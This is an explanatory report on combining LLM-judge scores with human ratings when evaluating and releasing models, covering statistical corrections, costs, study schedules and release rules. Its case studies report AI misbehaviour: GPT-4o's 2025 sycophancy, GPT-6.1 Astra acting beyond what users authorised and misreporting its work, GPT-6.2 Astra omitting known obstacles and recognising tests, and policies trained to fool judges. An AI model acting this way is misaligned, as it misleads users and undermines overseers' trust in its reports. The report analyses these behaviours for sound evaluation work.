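Gao, Sicilia and Shi also compared corrected and uncorrected estimates by repeatedly drawing samples from translation data in which people had rated everything, so they knew the true difference between each pair of systems. The 95% intervals from an LLM-based metric alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. Both systems in each pair translated the same texts. Using different texts would have raised the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average across six datasets.

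*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulated data to show that correcting a judge's scores with human ratings can reverse a conclusion. A developer adds plain-writing rules to a system prompt and compares 60 responses written with the rules to 60 written without them. The rules improve quality by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shorten the responses, and the judge favours longer ones. The judge looks excellent by a standard measure of agreement, at 0.83, but its scores show no effect, with a difference of −0.08 points and an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. After the developer rates 15 responses of each kind, the corrected difference is 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

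Arawjo therefore recommends correcting the scores no matter how well the judge agrees with people. In one simulation, a biased judge with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 caused uncorrected tests to show a false difference about 37% of the time instead of 5%. Arawjo also suggests having people rate at least 30 items for each model, aiming for a ρ² of 0.4 or more, and not using the judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

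For closely matched models, a ρ² of 0.4 means about 82% agreement, which many preference judges don't reach. The lower cutoff is sensible for a study with 30 human ratings, where the estimate of λ is noisy, but it seems too strict for a release study with thousands. At a ρ² of 0.09, 40,000 automatic comparisons from a judge the team already has would still reduce the human ratings needed from 4,000 to about 3,670.

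### When the judge is no better than the model

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider pass-or-fail scores, with true scores for a random sample of responses and a judge's scores for many more. They prove that no unbiased estimate based only on these scores has a lower variance than the one with the best λ. In such an estimate, each human rating is therefore worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) human ratings used alone.

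Their main theorem limits ρ² itself. Let b be the share of responses that are truly good and a the share on which the judge gives the true score. If

0.5 ≤ a ≤ b

then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at best double the value of the human ratings. The condition describes a judge that makes mistakes at least as often as the model it evaluates.

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly, so each makes 100 mistakes. If the judge misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, only half of its rejections are justified. ρ² is then 0.20, and each human rating is worth 1.25 ratings used without the judge. The best case for a judge that makes 100 mistakes is to catch all 100 wrong answers and reject 100 right ones, which gives a ρ² of 0.44 and a factor of 1.8.

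Dorner and colleagues checked the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail scores, the factor exceeded 2 only when the strongest models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Replacing the judge's yes-or-no verdict with the probability it assigned to an answer always helped. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor then rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. Dorner and colleagues also extended the theorem to these probability scores, though only for the λ-weighted estimate.

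The condition fits questions with right answers better than it fits preferences. A release candidate might win 52% of comparisons, and almost any useful judge agrees with people more often than that, so the theorem doesn't apply. The first result still applies, and to save a factor of 2, the judge would have to agree with individual raters about 85% of the time. For ordinary chat, disagreement between people is likely to limit the saving before the judge's ability does.

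Dorner and colleagues mention that savings can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when a team has enough data to train a specialised judge. In their tests of leading models, sampling by category rarely produced savings above a factor of 2.

### Old checkpoints

Teams can use data from earlier checkpoints to plan a study, but not to correct its result. If a team plans for an R² of 0.7 and the true value is 0.4, its 65 human ratings and 2,000 automatic ones give only the precision of about 106 human ratings, instead of 200. The estimate is still unbiased, but its interval will be wider than planned. Kim advises using a cautious value of R² or trying a range of values. If a pilot with 30 ratings finds an R² of 0.7, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.47 to 0.85, and a true value of 0.47 would require 112 human ratings instead of 65.

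Reusing an old correction is more dangerous. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction based on the judge's error rates, which a team might be tempted to measure once and keep. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a checkpoint is right 60% of the time, the judge will accept 66% of its answers, and the error rates recover the true figure:

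(66 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 60%

Now suppose that training against this judge teaches the policy to write more convincing wrong answers, so the judge accepts 50% of them. Accuracy is still 60%, but the judge accepts 74% of all answers. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 73%, an apparent gain of 13 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that one correction may not fit two models equally well, which makes comparisons less reliable than estimates for a single model. The human ratings therefore need to cover both the candidate itself and the model it would replace.

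The automatic scores must also be new. If the candidate was chosen because it had the highest judge win rate of ten checkpoints on a set of prompts, that win rate is inflated, by about 3.2 points in the earlier example. Combining it with human ratings on fresh prompts would add λ times the inflation to the final estimate, or about 1.5 points with a λ of 0.46.

### Human samples that aren't random

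The correction assumes that the judge is as far off on the rated responses as on the rest. This assumption fails if raters skip long technical answers and the judge overrates those most. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, found that when an item's chance of getting a label depends on what that label would be, every method they tried was biased, including using human labels alone. Adding more automatic ratings narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove this bias.

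Unequal sampling is fine if the team sets and records the probabilities. For example, people could rate half of the pairs on which two judges disagree and a tenth of the others, and the team would weight those ratings by 2 and 10 respectively. The team can't weight this way for responses that raters chose to skip, because it doesn't know how likely each response was to be rated. Reassigning skipped responses to other raters is safer than replacing them with easier responses.

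The team also can't use the same ratings both to improve the judge's prompt and to correct its scores. The judge would make smaller errors on those responses than on others, so the correction would be too small. Arawjo recommends setting aside separate ratings for tuning, and counts even informal prompt changes made after looking at disagreements as tuning.

### Biased raters

The corrected estimate approximates the average human rating, so it includes any bias that raters share. If crowd raters overlook errors in confident answers and the judge catches them, the correction will wrongly raise the judge's lower scores. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, the AI checker was right more often than single raters, so correcting it with their verdicts could have made the accuracy estimate worse.

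For factual accuracy, experts should therefore supply the small sample. The cheap ratings don't have to come from a machine. Boyeau and colleagues and Dorner and colleagues both point out that the same mathematics works for crowd ratings corrected by experts. A team could have crowd raters check 4,000 responses and experts check a random 300 of them. Kim's method can't correct for disagreement among experts about what a good answer is.

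### Failures too rare for the sample

A small random sample will probably miss rare failures. Llama 2-Chat falsely refused at most about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, so a random sample of 200 would have had less than a 10% chance of including even one false refusal. If the judge also misses these failures, the data won't reveal them.

The usual interval can then be badly misleading. If the judge and the raters both find no failures in the 200 responses, every difference is 0, and the formula treats the judge as perfect. But finding no failures in 200 responses is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. Arawjo describes the same problem and suggests adding two invented items for each model, one where the judge is slightly too generous and one where it is slightly too harsh. This widens the interval without changing the estimated bias.

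Having people check every response the judge flags helps with the failures the judge can recognise. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 2,000 responses and people confirm 12 as failures, then find none in a random 200 of the other 1,980. The estimated failure rate is 0.6%, but up to 1.5% of the unflagged responses could be failures, so the true rate could be as high as about 2%. Lowering that upper limit takes more human ratings of unflagged responses, or prompts written to provoke the failure.

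## Cost, delay and how often to bring in human raters

Combining human and automatic ratings can cut the number of human ratings a study needs, by about a fifth for typical chat preferences, but every candidate still needs some human ratings of its own. Collecting human ratings less often saves money and delays training less, but it gives the automatic judge's mistakes more time to build up.

### Prices and turnaround times

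The price of an LLM judge depends mainly on how much text it reads and writes. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) puts a call with about 3,000 tokens of input and 400 of output at 1.4 cents, using a price for GPT-4.1 of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Judging a pair of responses in both orders takes two calls, or about 3 cents.

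Marking one response against one criterion can be much cheaper. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), 1,000 such marks cost between $0.37 and $4.11, depending on the LLM. Long responses cost more to mark. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a cost of $130.06 for 5,586 marks on long research reports, or 2.3 cents each.

Human comparisons cost roughly 30 times as much as the LLM judge's. Prolific, a platform for recruiting raters, recommends paying them at least $12 an hour. Its pricing page, *Get expert human feedback, fast*, lists a usual fee for companies of 42.8% on top of raters' pay, which brings the total to about $17 an hour, or 86 cents for a comparison that takes three minutes.

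Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers 30 cents per comparison for *AlpacaFarm*. The workers earned a median of $21 an hour, so they probably spent less than a minute on each pair of short responses. Interconnects estimated that Llama 2's comparisons cost $8 million, which works out at about $5.60 each, but those annotators also wrote the prompts.

Expert raters cost much more. In *AI Trainer Salary*, Mercor, which recruits specialists for AI developers, gives typical pay for expert-level work as $75 to $200 an hour. Developers pay more than the experts receive. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that experts earn more than $85 an hour on average and that payments to contractors make up 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. These figures imply that developers pay about $120 to $140 an hour. At that rate, the hour-long expert comparisons that Patwardhan and colleagues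 collected for GDPval would cost about $260,000 for each model tested.

The difference in speed is just as large. Three LLM judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* took between 2 and 20 minutes to mark 406 items, with eight requests running at a time. Crowd workers can also be fast. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024) collected 127,080 labels for short pieces of text in four batches on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and workers finished each batch within a day. But the team also has to write instructions, run a pilot and check the results, so *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, gives typical times of days for human evaluation and hours for an LLM judge.

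Much of the published evidence on the price and speed of crowd work comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed on September 30, 2026, according to its *Pricing* page. Teams now have to use other platforms, which may be slower or more expensive.

### One development cycle, costed three ways

A hypothetical team trains for 12 weekly rounds, saves eight checkpoints in each and produces a major version every four weeks. An LLM judge compares every checkpoint with the current release on 1,000 prompts, judging each pair of responses twice with the order swapped. That takes 192,000 calls and costs about $2,700.

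Each crowd study collects one rating on each of 4,900 prompts, enough to detect a 52% win rate with 80% power, and a second rating on a fifth of them. At three minutes per rating, a study takes 294 rater-hours and costs about $5,000. For each major version, experts also spend 15 minutes checking each of 300 pairs for errors, which costs about $9,800. For the table, we assume that a study takes three working days from start to finish and that the judge's hidden error grows by one percentage point of win rate per round.

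| | People every round | People at major versions | No people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | $2,700 | $2,700 | $2,700 |
| Crowd studies | $60,500 | $15,100 | $0 |
| Expert checks | $29,400 | $29,400 | $0 |
| Total | $92,600 | $47,200 | $2,700 |
| Rater time | 3,750 hours | 1,110 hours | 0 |
| Working days lost, if training waits for results | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| Error that builds up between human studies | 1 point | 4 points | 12 points |

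Even when people take part in every round, the judge picks the best of the eight checkpoints and people check only that one. If people compared all eight with the current release, the crowd studies alone would cost about $484,000 and keep 59 full-time raters busy every week.

For a large developer, the extra $45,000 for a study in every round is a small sum. The delay matters more, because 36 working days would lengthen a 60-day cycle by more than half. The last stage of Llama 2's training took 18 to 37 hours, so a three-day study would have taken longer than that stage. A team can continue training while people rate a version, but it will then have built on that version before learning whether people like it.

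### People in every round: Anthropic in 2022

Anthropic's 2022 project used human raters throughout and largely avoided the extra cost, because their comparisons also served as training data. Bai and colleagues relied on about 30 regular crowdworkers, roughly half from Mechanical Turk and half from the freelance marketplace Upwork. The team updated its models roughly weekly for about five weeks, during which crowdworkers supplied 22,000 helpfulness comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. The team often gave them several models at once, partly to see which did better.

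A week's comparisons give less precise results when they are divided among several models. If they had been split equally among three pairs of models, each pair would have had about 1,500, enough to detect a lead of roughly 3.6 points. The real precision was probably lower, because some comparisons were between two responses from the same model, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons, which are not independent.

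The weekly comparisons also became harder. Anthropic's final reward model agreed with people on 74% of pairs from the earliest models, but only 67% of pairs from the models trained during the weekly updates. A team that keeps its weekly study the same size may learn less from it as the models improve.

Bai and colleagues converted reward-model scores into predicted Elo ratings for checkpoints along a training run, then had crowdworkers compare the same checkpoints. The crowdworkers' comparisons showed that the predictions significantly overstated the improvement. Much of the gap came from the prompts. The team had computed the scores on held-out prompts, where the policy wrote one response at the end of an existing conversation, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with two models at once.

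The fresh comparisons were also valuable for training. The team trained two policies with the same settings and the same amount of preference data, one using data only from the earliest model and the other using data that included comparisons from the updated models. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy.

Bai and colleagues had raters available every week but still described having people test successive checkpoints as potentially "slow and expensive". Between human tests, they looked for overoptimization automatically, using reward models trained on separate halves of the data.

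### Simulated raters: AlpacaFarm in 2023

Dubois and colleagues at Stanford tested replacing human raters with LLMs, using a pool of 13 simulated raters built from different OpenAI models and prompts. Judging 1,000 pairs cost $12 with the pool and $300 with crowdworkers. The pool agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, and another person agreed with that majority 66% of the time.

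The team then ran the whole process twice, once with simulated raters supplying both the training preferences and the evaluation, and once with people doing both. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 across all methods and outside models, and 0.94 without the outside models, which the team had not trained. Much of the ranking was easy because the models varied so widely, with people preferring an untuned model to the reference in 6.5% of comparisons and GPT-4 in 69.8%.

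The simulated raters ordered two pairs of models differently from people. People preferred a model tuned on 10,000 example answers to the reference 44.3% of the time, and one tuned on 52,000 only 40.7% of the time, but the simulated raters reversed their order. People also placed the model trained with PPO slightly ahead of ChatGPT, while the simulated raters put ChatGPT well ahead. Dubois and colleagues did not consider either a major mistake. They had limited ChatGPT to short responses, and both people and simulated raters tended to prefer longer ones, so the human result does not show that the smaller PPO model was better in ordinary use.

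The simulation was much less reliable for producing a finished model. The team asked people to judge PPO models that started from the same model but were trained on preferences from different sources.

| Source of the training preferences | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| The simulated pool, with a quarter of its choices reversed | 43% |

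The team had reversed some choices to imitate the inconsistency of human raters. Training on the pool's preferences raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% in the simulated evaluation, but people saw no improvement. A team without human raters would have believed that it had gained about ten points.

Training on preferences from the single GPT-4 prompt produced a better model, but it hid the point at which further training stopped helping. With both human raters and the simulated pool, win rates eventually fell as the reward-model score rose, but they kept rising when GPT-4 was both the source of preferences and the evaluator. Dubois and colleagues warn that this would lead researchers to think they could train for much longer than they could.

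AlpacaFarm is therefore good evidence for using simulated raters to compare training methods, but it also gives reason not to use them to approve a particular model. It also assumes access to an LLM much stronger than the one being trained, which, as Dubois and colleagues point out, developers of the strongest models don't have.

Newer judges don't remove the need for people either. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 and human graders ranked the same work. The average correlation between their rankings for a task was only 0.375 when they compared pieces of work directly and 0.200 when they scored them with rubrics.

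### What recent reports disclose

Work from 2025 and 2026 ranges from repeated human comparisons to almost complete reliance on automatic judges.

| Work | Human evidence | Automatic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *CharacterFlywheel* | Win rates of new versions over previous ones | Reward-model win rates for new versions |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Blind comparisons by experts between models' and professionals' work | A grader, offered as a cheaper approximation |
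| *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* | A blind check of 150 pairs by three internal annotators | The main evaluation |
| Kumaresan and colleagues | A blind check of 30 pairs from earlier checkpoints, and none of the released model | The main evaluation |

The small check in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* was worth doing. A majority vote of four LLM judges split 95 to 35 between the original model and its trained successor, while two of the human annotators split much more evenly, 77 to 58 and 82 to 51.

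These examples don't show how the largest developers compare one version of a flagship model with the previous one. GDPval includes flagship models, but it compares their work with that of professionals. The absence of a human study from a model's documentation is weak evidence that none took place, because Reuel and colleagues found that published results often leave out much simpler details.

### An illustrative schedule

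A simple model shows how the size of a human study affects how often it is worth running. Suppose the judge overstates the gain in each round by b points of win rate, and these errors add up. A study with n ratings has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about

m = 140/√n points

when the two models are closely matched. The hidden error reaches that size after m/b rounds, which is a reasonable interval between studies.

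| Overstatement per round | 1,225 ratings (detects 4 points) | 4,900 ratings (detects 2 points) | 19,600 ratings (detects 1 point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8 rounds | 4 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 1 point | 4 rounds | 2 rounds | 1 round |
| 2 points | 2 rounds | 1 round | 1 round |

If the overstatement grows by one point each round, a study of 4,900 ratings has only a 29% chance of detecting it after one round and an 80% chance after two. Running the study every round instead of every two rounds doubles the cost for a 29% chance of finding the problem a week earlier.

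The team should also keep an older version that people have already rated and compare the new version with it in the next study. If each study compares the new version only with the one before it, adding up the results of two studies gives just a 51% chance of detecting the two-point error, because each study has its own sampling error. A single study that compares the new version with the one from two rounds ago has a better chance of detecting the error and needs half the ratings.

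Detecting smaller errors quickly becomes expensive. The average number of ratings per round is n divided by the interval, which works out at

19,600 × b/m³

With b at 1, a team that wants to catch four-point errors needs about 310 ratings per round. Catching two-point errors takes 2,450, and one-point errors 19,600. Each time the team halves the size of error it wants to catch, it needs four times as many ratings per study and has to run studies twice as often.

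If training continues during a study that takes d rounds, the hidden error grows from m to m + bd before the team sees the results. With b at 1 and 4,900 ratings, a team that waits two weeks for results would learn of a two-point error when the latest version already has a four-point one. A smaller study that finishes in three days could be more useful.

The model treats the judge's estimate as exact, which would take many automatic comparisons, and adds win rates together, which is a reasonable approximation only near 50%. It also assumes that the judge overstates the gain by the same amount each round. If the overstatement instead grew from half a point in the first round to one, 1.5 and two points in the next three, it would total five points after four rounds. Overoptimization can speed up in this way, so later rounds may need shorter intervals between human evaluations.

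A team can estimate b from its own earlier studies. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the lowest win rate the reward model gave a new version was 1.1 points above the highest that human raters gave one, so an overstatement of one point per round is not a pessimistic assumption. But if the judge always overstates gains by four points, the team can subtract four. The schedule for human ratings should therefore depend on the part of the error that the team can't predict.

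### Events that should bring a study forward

A fixed schedule for human ratings works only while the automatic judge's errors keep growing at about the same rate. Anything that could change that rate, or cause a sudden jump in errors, is a reason to bring in human raters earlier.

A new judge is the simplest case, since the team estimated b using the old one. In *Autorubric*, two LLM judges ranked three research systems in the same order, but one gave consistently higher scores and cost about a sixth as much. A team that switched to the cheaper judge halfway through a cycle could mistake the higher scores for an improvement. Rescoring the old versions with the new judge would correct that, but would not show whether the new judge has worse blind spots.

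A human check is also needed when the source of reward changes, even if the evaluation judge stays the same. In AlpacaFarm, switching the training preferences from the simulated pool to a single GPT-4 prompt raised the human win rate from 43% to 50%, and another change could just as easily lower it.

KL divergence can show when a policy has moved beyond the range that people have checked. Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL for much of training, and suggested that such regularities might help to detect unexpected behaviour. A team could record the highest √KL at which people have rated a checkpoint and order another human check when a new checkpoint exceeds it by 20%. If people have rated checkpoints up to a KL of 25 (√KL = 5), the limit would be a KL of 36 (√KL = 6). When a round begins from a new starting policy, the team should measure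 KL from the last version that people rated, because KL measured from the new policy would start again at zero.

Unusually high scores are also a warning sign. At an earlier stage of Anthropic's project, many policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever users expressed displeasure. Their harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the human comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while their helpfulness scores were well within the range. Comparing the policies' scores with those in the human data takes minutes and would have shown that people should examine harmlessness.

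Disagreement between automatic judges should also trigger a human check, particularly if the win rate rises under the training judge but falls under an independent one. A new type of user or task should trigger one too. Anthropic's reward model scored checkpoints differently on held-out prompts and on real crowdworker conversations, although both involved general requests for help, and a move into a new language or into medical advice is a much larger change.

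Most of these checks can be small. A study with 400 ratings can detect a difference of about seven points, takes 20 hours of rater time and costs about $340 at the crowd price above. If each of five triggers went off by mistake in 5% of rounds, independently of the others, there would be at least one false alarm in 23% of rounds, or about three rounds in a 12-round cycle. Checking those rounds would cost around $1,000 in total, so the triggers can be fairly sensitive.

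*RSI Arena* (2026) gives an example of a quick check with human raters. The project collected people's votes on chat models trained by AI systems, along with an instruction-tuned model from Nvidia. When voting closed, the order of the leading models was still uncertain, so the researchers ran another round with three of them, which took a few hours and collected 121 votes. Nvidia's model beat the one trained by GPT-6 Astra by 39 votes to 18, a clear result. The model trained by DeepSeek beat the Astra-trained one by only 18 to 10, which could easily be chance.

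Even the clear result needs some care, because a quick vote can show which model people prefer, but the team still has to find out why. In the ratings for that stage, which include most of the extra votes, Nvidia's model was well ahead of the Astra-trained one. The two were level after the researchers adjusted for style, including length.

A small check that finds no error should not postpone the next full study or reset the count of rounds since the last one, because 400 ratings would detect a two-point error only about 13% of the time.

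## Deciding whether to release when the results agree or conflict

At the end of a human study, a team has win rates from raters and from the judge, error counts from experts and notes from internal testers. These results often conflict, and people who have worked on a candidate for a month are inclined to trust the ones that favour it. A release rule guards against this by setting the standard each result must meet before anyone sees the results.

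### Writing the rule

The simplest rule sets a threshold for the main result, such as a 95% interval for the human win rate that lies entirely above 50%. This isn't enough, because an average can hide a serious fault in a small category. Suppose 5% of requests are medical, and people prefer the candidate on 54% of other requests but on only 35% of medical ones. Its overall win rate is

0.95 × 54% + 0.05 × 35% = 53%

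The candidate passes, although people prefer the current release on almost two-thirds of medical questions. It would fail if medical questions had a separate minimum.

The rule also needs a regression check, which compares the candidate with the current release on things users already rely on. OpenAI ran one for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 flagship model, by simulating more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

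A small study often misses real regressions, so "no significant regression" is a weak standard for passing a candidate. With 200 prompts in a category, a candidate with a true win rate of 45% has a 71% chance of passing. The team could instead require the confidence interval for the win rate to be entirely above 45%, but then a candidate exactly as good as the current release would fail 71% of the time. With about 780 prompts, that candidate would have an 80% chance of passing. If five categories each had this requirement and that many prompts, and their errors were independent, it would have only a 33% chance of passing all five. The team should therefore set strict requirements for only a few categories and treat poor results elsewhere as a reason to collect more ratings.

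Someone must also be able to block a candidate that passes every threshold, because the thresholds cover only the faults the team expected. The rule should name that person or group, preferably someone who didn't train the candidate. It should also name who can waive a floor and require them to give a written reason. The Agaram team fixed a rule in advance, but that rule governed what the team could claim and left the first author free to release the model.

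How much doubt should block a release depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a needless delay costs D, a bad release costs L, and a delay would reveal the fault if there is one. Delaying is then the better choice when the probability that the candidate is bad exceeds

D / (D + L)

If a bad release does ten times as much harm as a needless delay, the developer should delay when the probability of a bad release is above 1/11, or about 9%. A company that runs its own model can reduce the harm from a bad release by releasing to a few users first and keeping the old version ready to restore. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so it should delay on weaker evidence.

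### When the judge and the raters agree or disagree

If both the judge and the raters prefer the candidate and it meets every floor, the team can release it. The candidate's lead will often be larger with the judge than with the raters, partly because the team chose it for its high judge score, so the team should report the raters' figure. The judge and the raters may also share a bias towards long or confident answers, so the team should still check the experts' error counts and the win rate at equal length.

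A candidate that only the judge prefers needs more investigation. Suppose the judge gives it a 56% win rate, while 4,000 human ratings give it 50.5%, with an interval from 49% to 52%. If the judge agreed with raters 70% of the time and made only random mistakes, its 56% would imply a human win rate of 65%. The interval rules this out, so the judge must be consistently favouring something that the raters don't value.

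The team should hold the candidate back and have people compare it with an earlier checkpoint from the same run. If people prefer the earlier one, training probably went on too long. If they don't, reading the pairs on which the judge and the raters disagreed may show what the judge is rewarding. The team can then use these ratings to retrain the judge, but will need new ones to test it.

There are two exceptions. An interval from 45% to 56% in the human evaluation is too wide to contradict the judge, so the team should run a larger study before deciding. An interval from 49% to 52% is a success if the team only needed to show that the candidate was no more than two points worse.

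Sometimes only the raters prefer the candidate. Since the judge usually chose the candidate, this tends to happen when the candidate's lead with the judge disappears on new prompts or when an independent judge disagrees with the training judge. The judge's scores may not reflect a real improvement, such as a better tone, or the raters may be overlooking errors in persuasive answers. Expert checks and questions with known answers can separate these explanations. If the candidate is at least as accurate as the current release, the team can release it, but should fix the judge before the next round. Otherwise, low judge scores may lead the team to discard other checkpoints with the same improvement.

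The hardest case is a complaint about something nobody has measured. A tester might say that the model has become preachy or agrees too easily, while every score looks good. One person's impression can't show how common the fault is, but it can suggest what to measure. The team can write prompts likely to provoke the fault, collect responses from the candidate and the current release, and have people mark which ones show the fault, without knowing which model wrote each one.

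With 200 prompts and one response from each model, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the fault from 10% to 20% of responses. Marking the 400 responses at three minutes each takes 20 hours, so three people could finish in a day. If the fault is real, the team should add the prompts to its regular tests, and it has to decide whether the fault is serious enough to block the release.

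### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite a complaint of this kind. GPT-4o then ran in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each, staff often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into one model and evaluated it for launch.

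The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations, also contributed in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly.

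Testing changes separately can miss harm that builds up across them. Suppose three changes each make a model 1.5 points worse. Tests that can detect only differences of four points or more will probably miss all three declines, but the model with all three changes will be at least 4.5 points worse if their effects add up or reinforce one another. The combined model therefore needs its own full evaluation.

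OpenAI's offline evaluations of the combined model, run on fixed datasets, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the model. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

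Internal experts also spent time talking to the model. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and uses them to catch what automatic evaluations and A/B tests might miss. Some experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI weighed these doubts against the good results and decided to launch because the users in the A/B test had responded well. It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

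The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automatic evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. This is a fair description of the decision, but it doesn't mean teams should simply trust people over metrics, because the A/B test recorded what people did and preferred, and the new reward came from people too. Much of the conflict was between users, who had shown which responses they liked at the time, and testers, who were experienced model designers judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

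The A/B test also had a weakness that a larger sample would not have fixed. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and OpenAI had just added a reward based on the same kind of feedback. If training had taught the model to earn thumbs-up by agreeing with people, this would have looked like an improvement in the test. The test also used side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which may favour flattery too. A human measure can therefore be overoptimized, just as an automatic judge can.

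OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gives another reason. The company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy one flattering answer but come to distrust a model that praises everything, and a brief test would probably detect only the enjoyment.

One failure doesn't show how often testers' doubts are right, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in 20 is bad, and testers have doubts about 90% of bad updates and a third of good ones. A doubt then raises the probability that an update is bad from 5% to about 12%. This exceeds the 9% threshold above, so a delay is justified, but about seven in eight such delays would be needless. A short, targeted test after each doubt is therefore more practical than cancelling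 the update.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. The account leaves out how strong a tester's doubt must be to block a launch and who would make the final decision.

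### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because of the model's behaviour. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model was less likely to give up when a task became hard, but sometimes went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and didn't always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. The model's greater persistence and its faults may be connected, since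 a model that keeps trying after its permitted methods fail has more opportunities to use one that isn't permitted. Averaging the results for all these behaviours could have hidden the faults.

It is not known exactly which tests led to the decision. Jain told the *Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the newspaper did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the predecessor, includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it deceives users when coding or when its search tool is broken. These tests match the faults Jain described, so they may include the two evaluations, but this is a guess.

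The decision is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches over a model's behaviour. But formal evaluations had also found a regression this time, so the decision doesn't show whether testers' doubts alone would now be enough to block a launch.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) probably covers this fault.

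This fault resembles one of those that stopped GPT-6.1. The new model may have been better than GPT-6.1 in this respect but still worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have accepted the regression in return for other improvements. Outsiders would need all three models' scores and the threshold to know which. thezvi also doubts that similar scores are reassuring, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises tests may behave better in them than in ordinary use.

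### MERCI Cards

In *MERCI Cards*, Komarla and Szymanski (2026) propose publishing the thresholds with the results. Their framework is for organisations that use language models in high-stakes work, and they demonstrate it on a legal application. It covers the choice of model, prompt and background material and does not involve RLHF, but its release rule could also apply to a release candidate.

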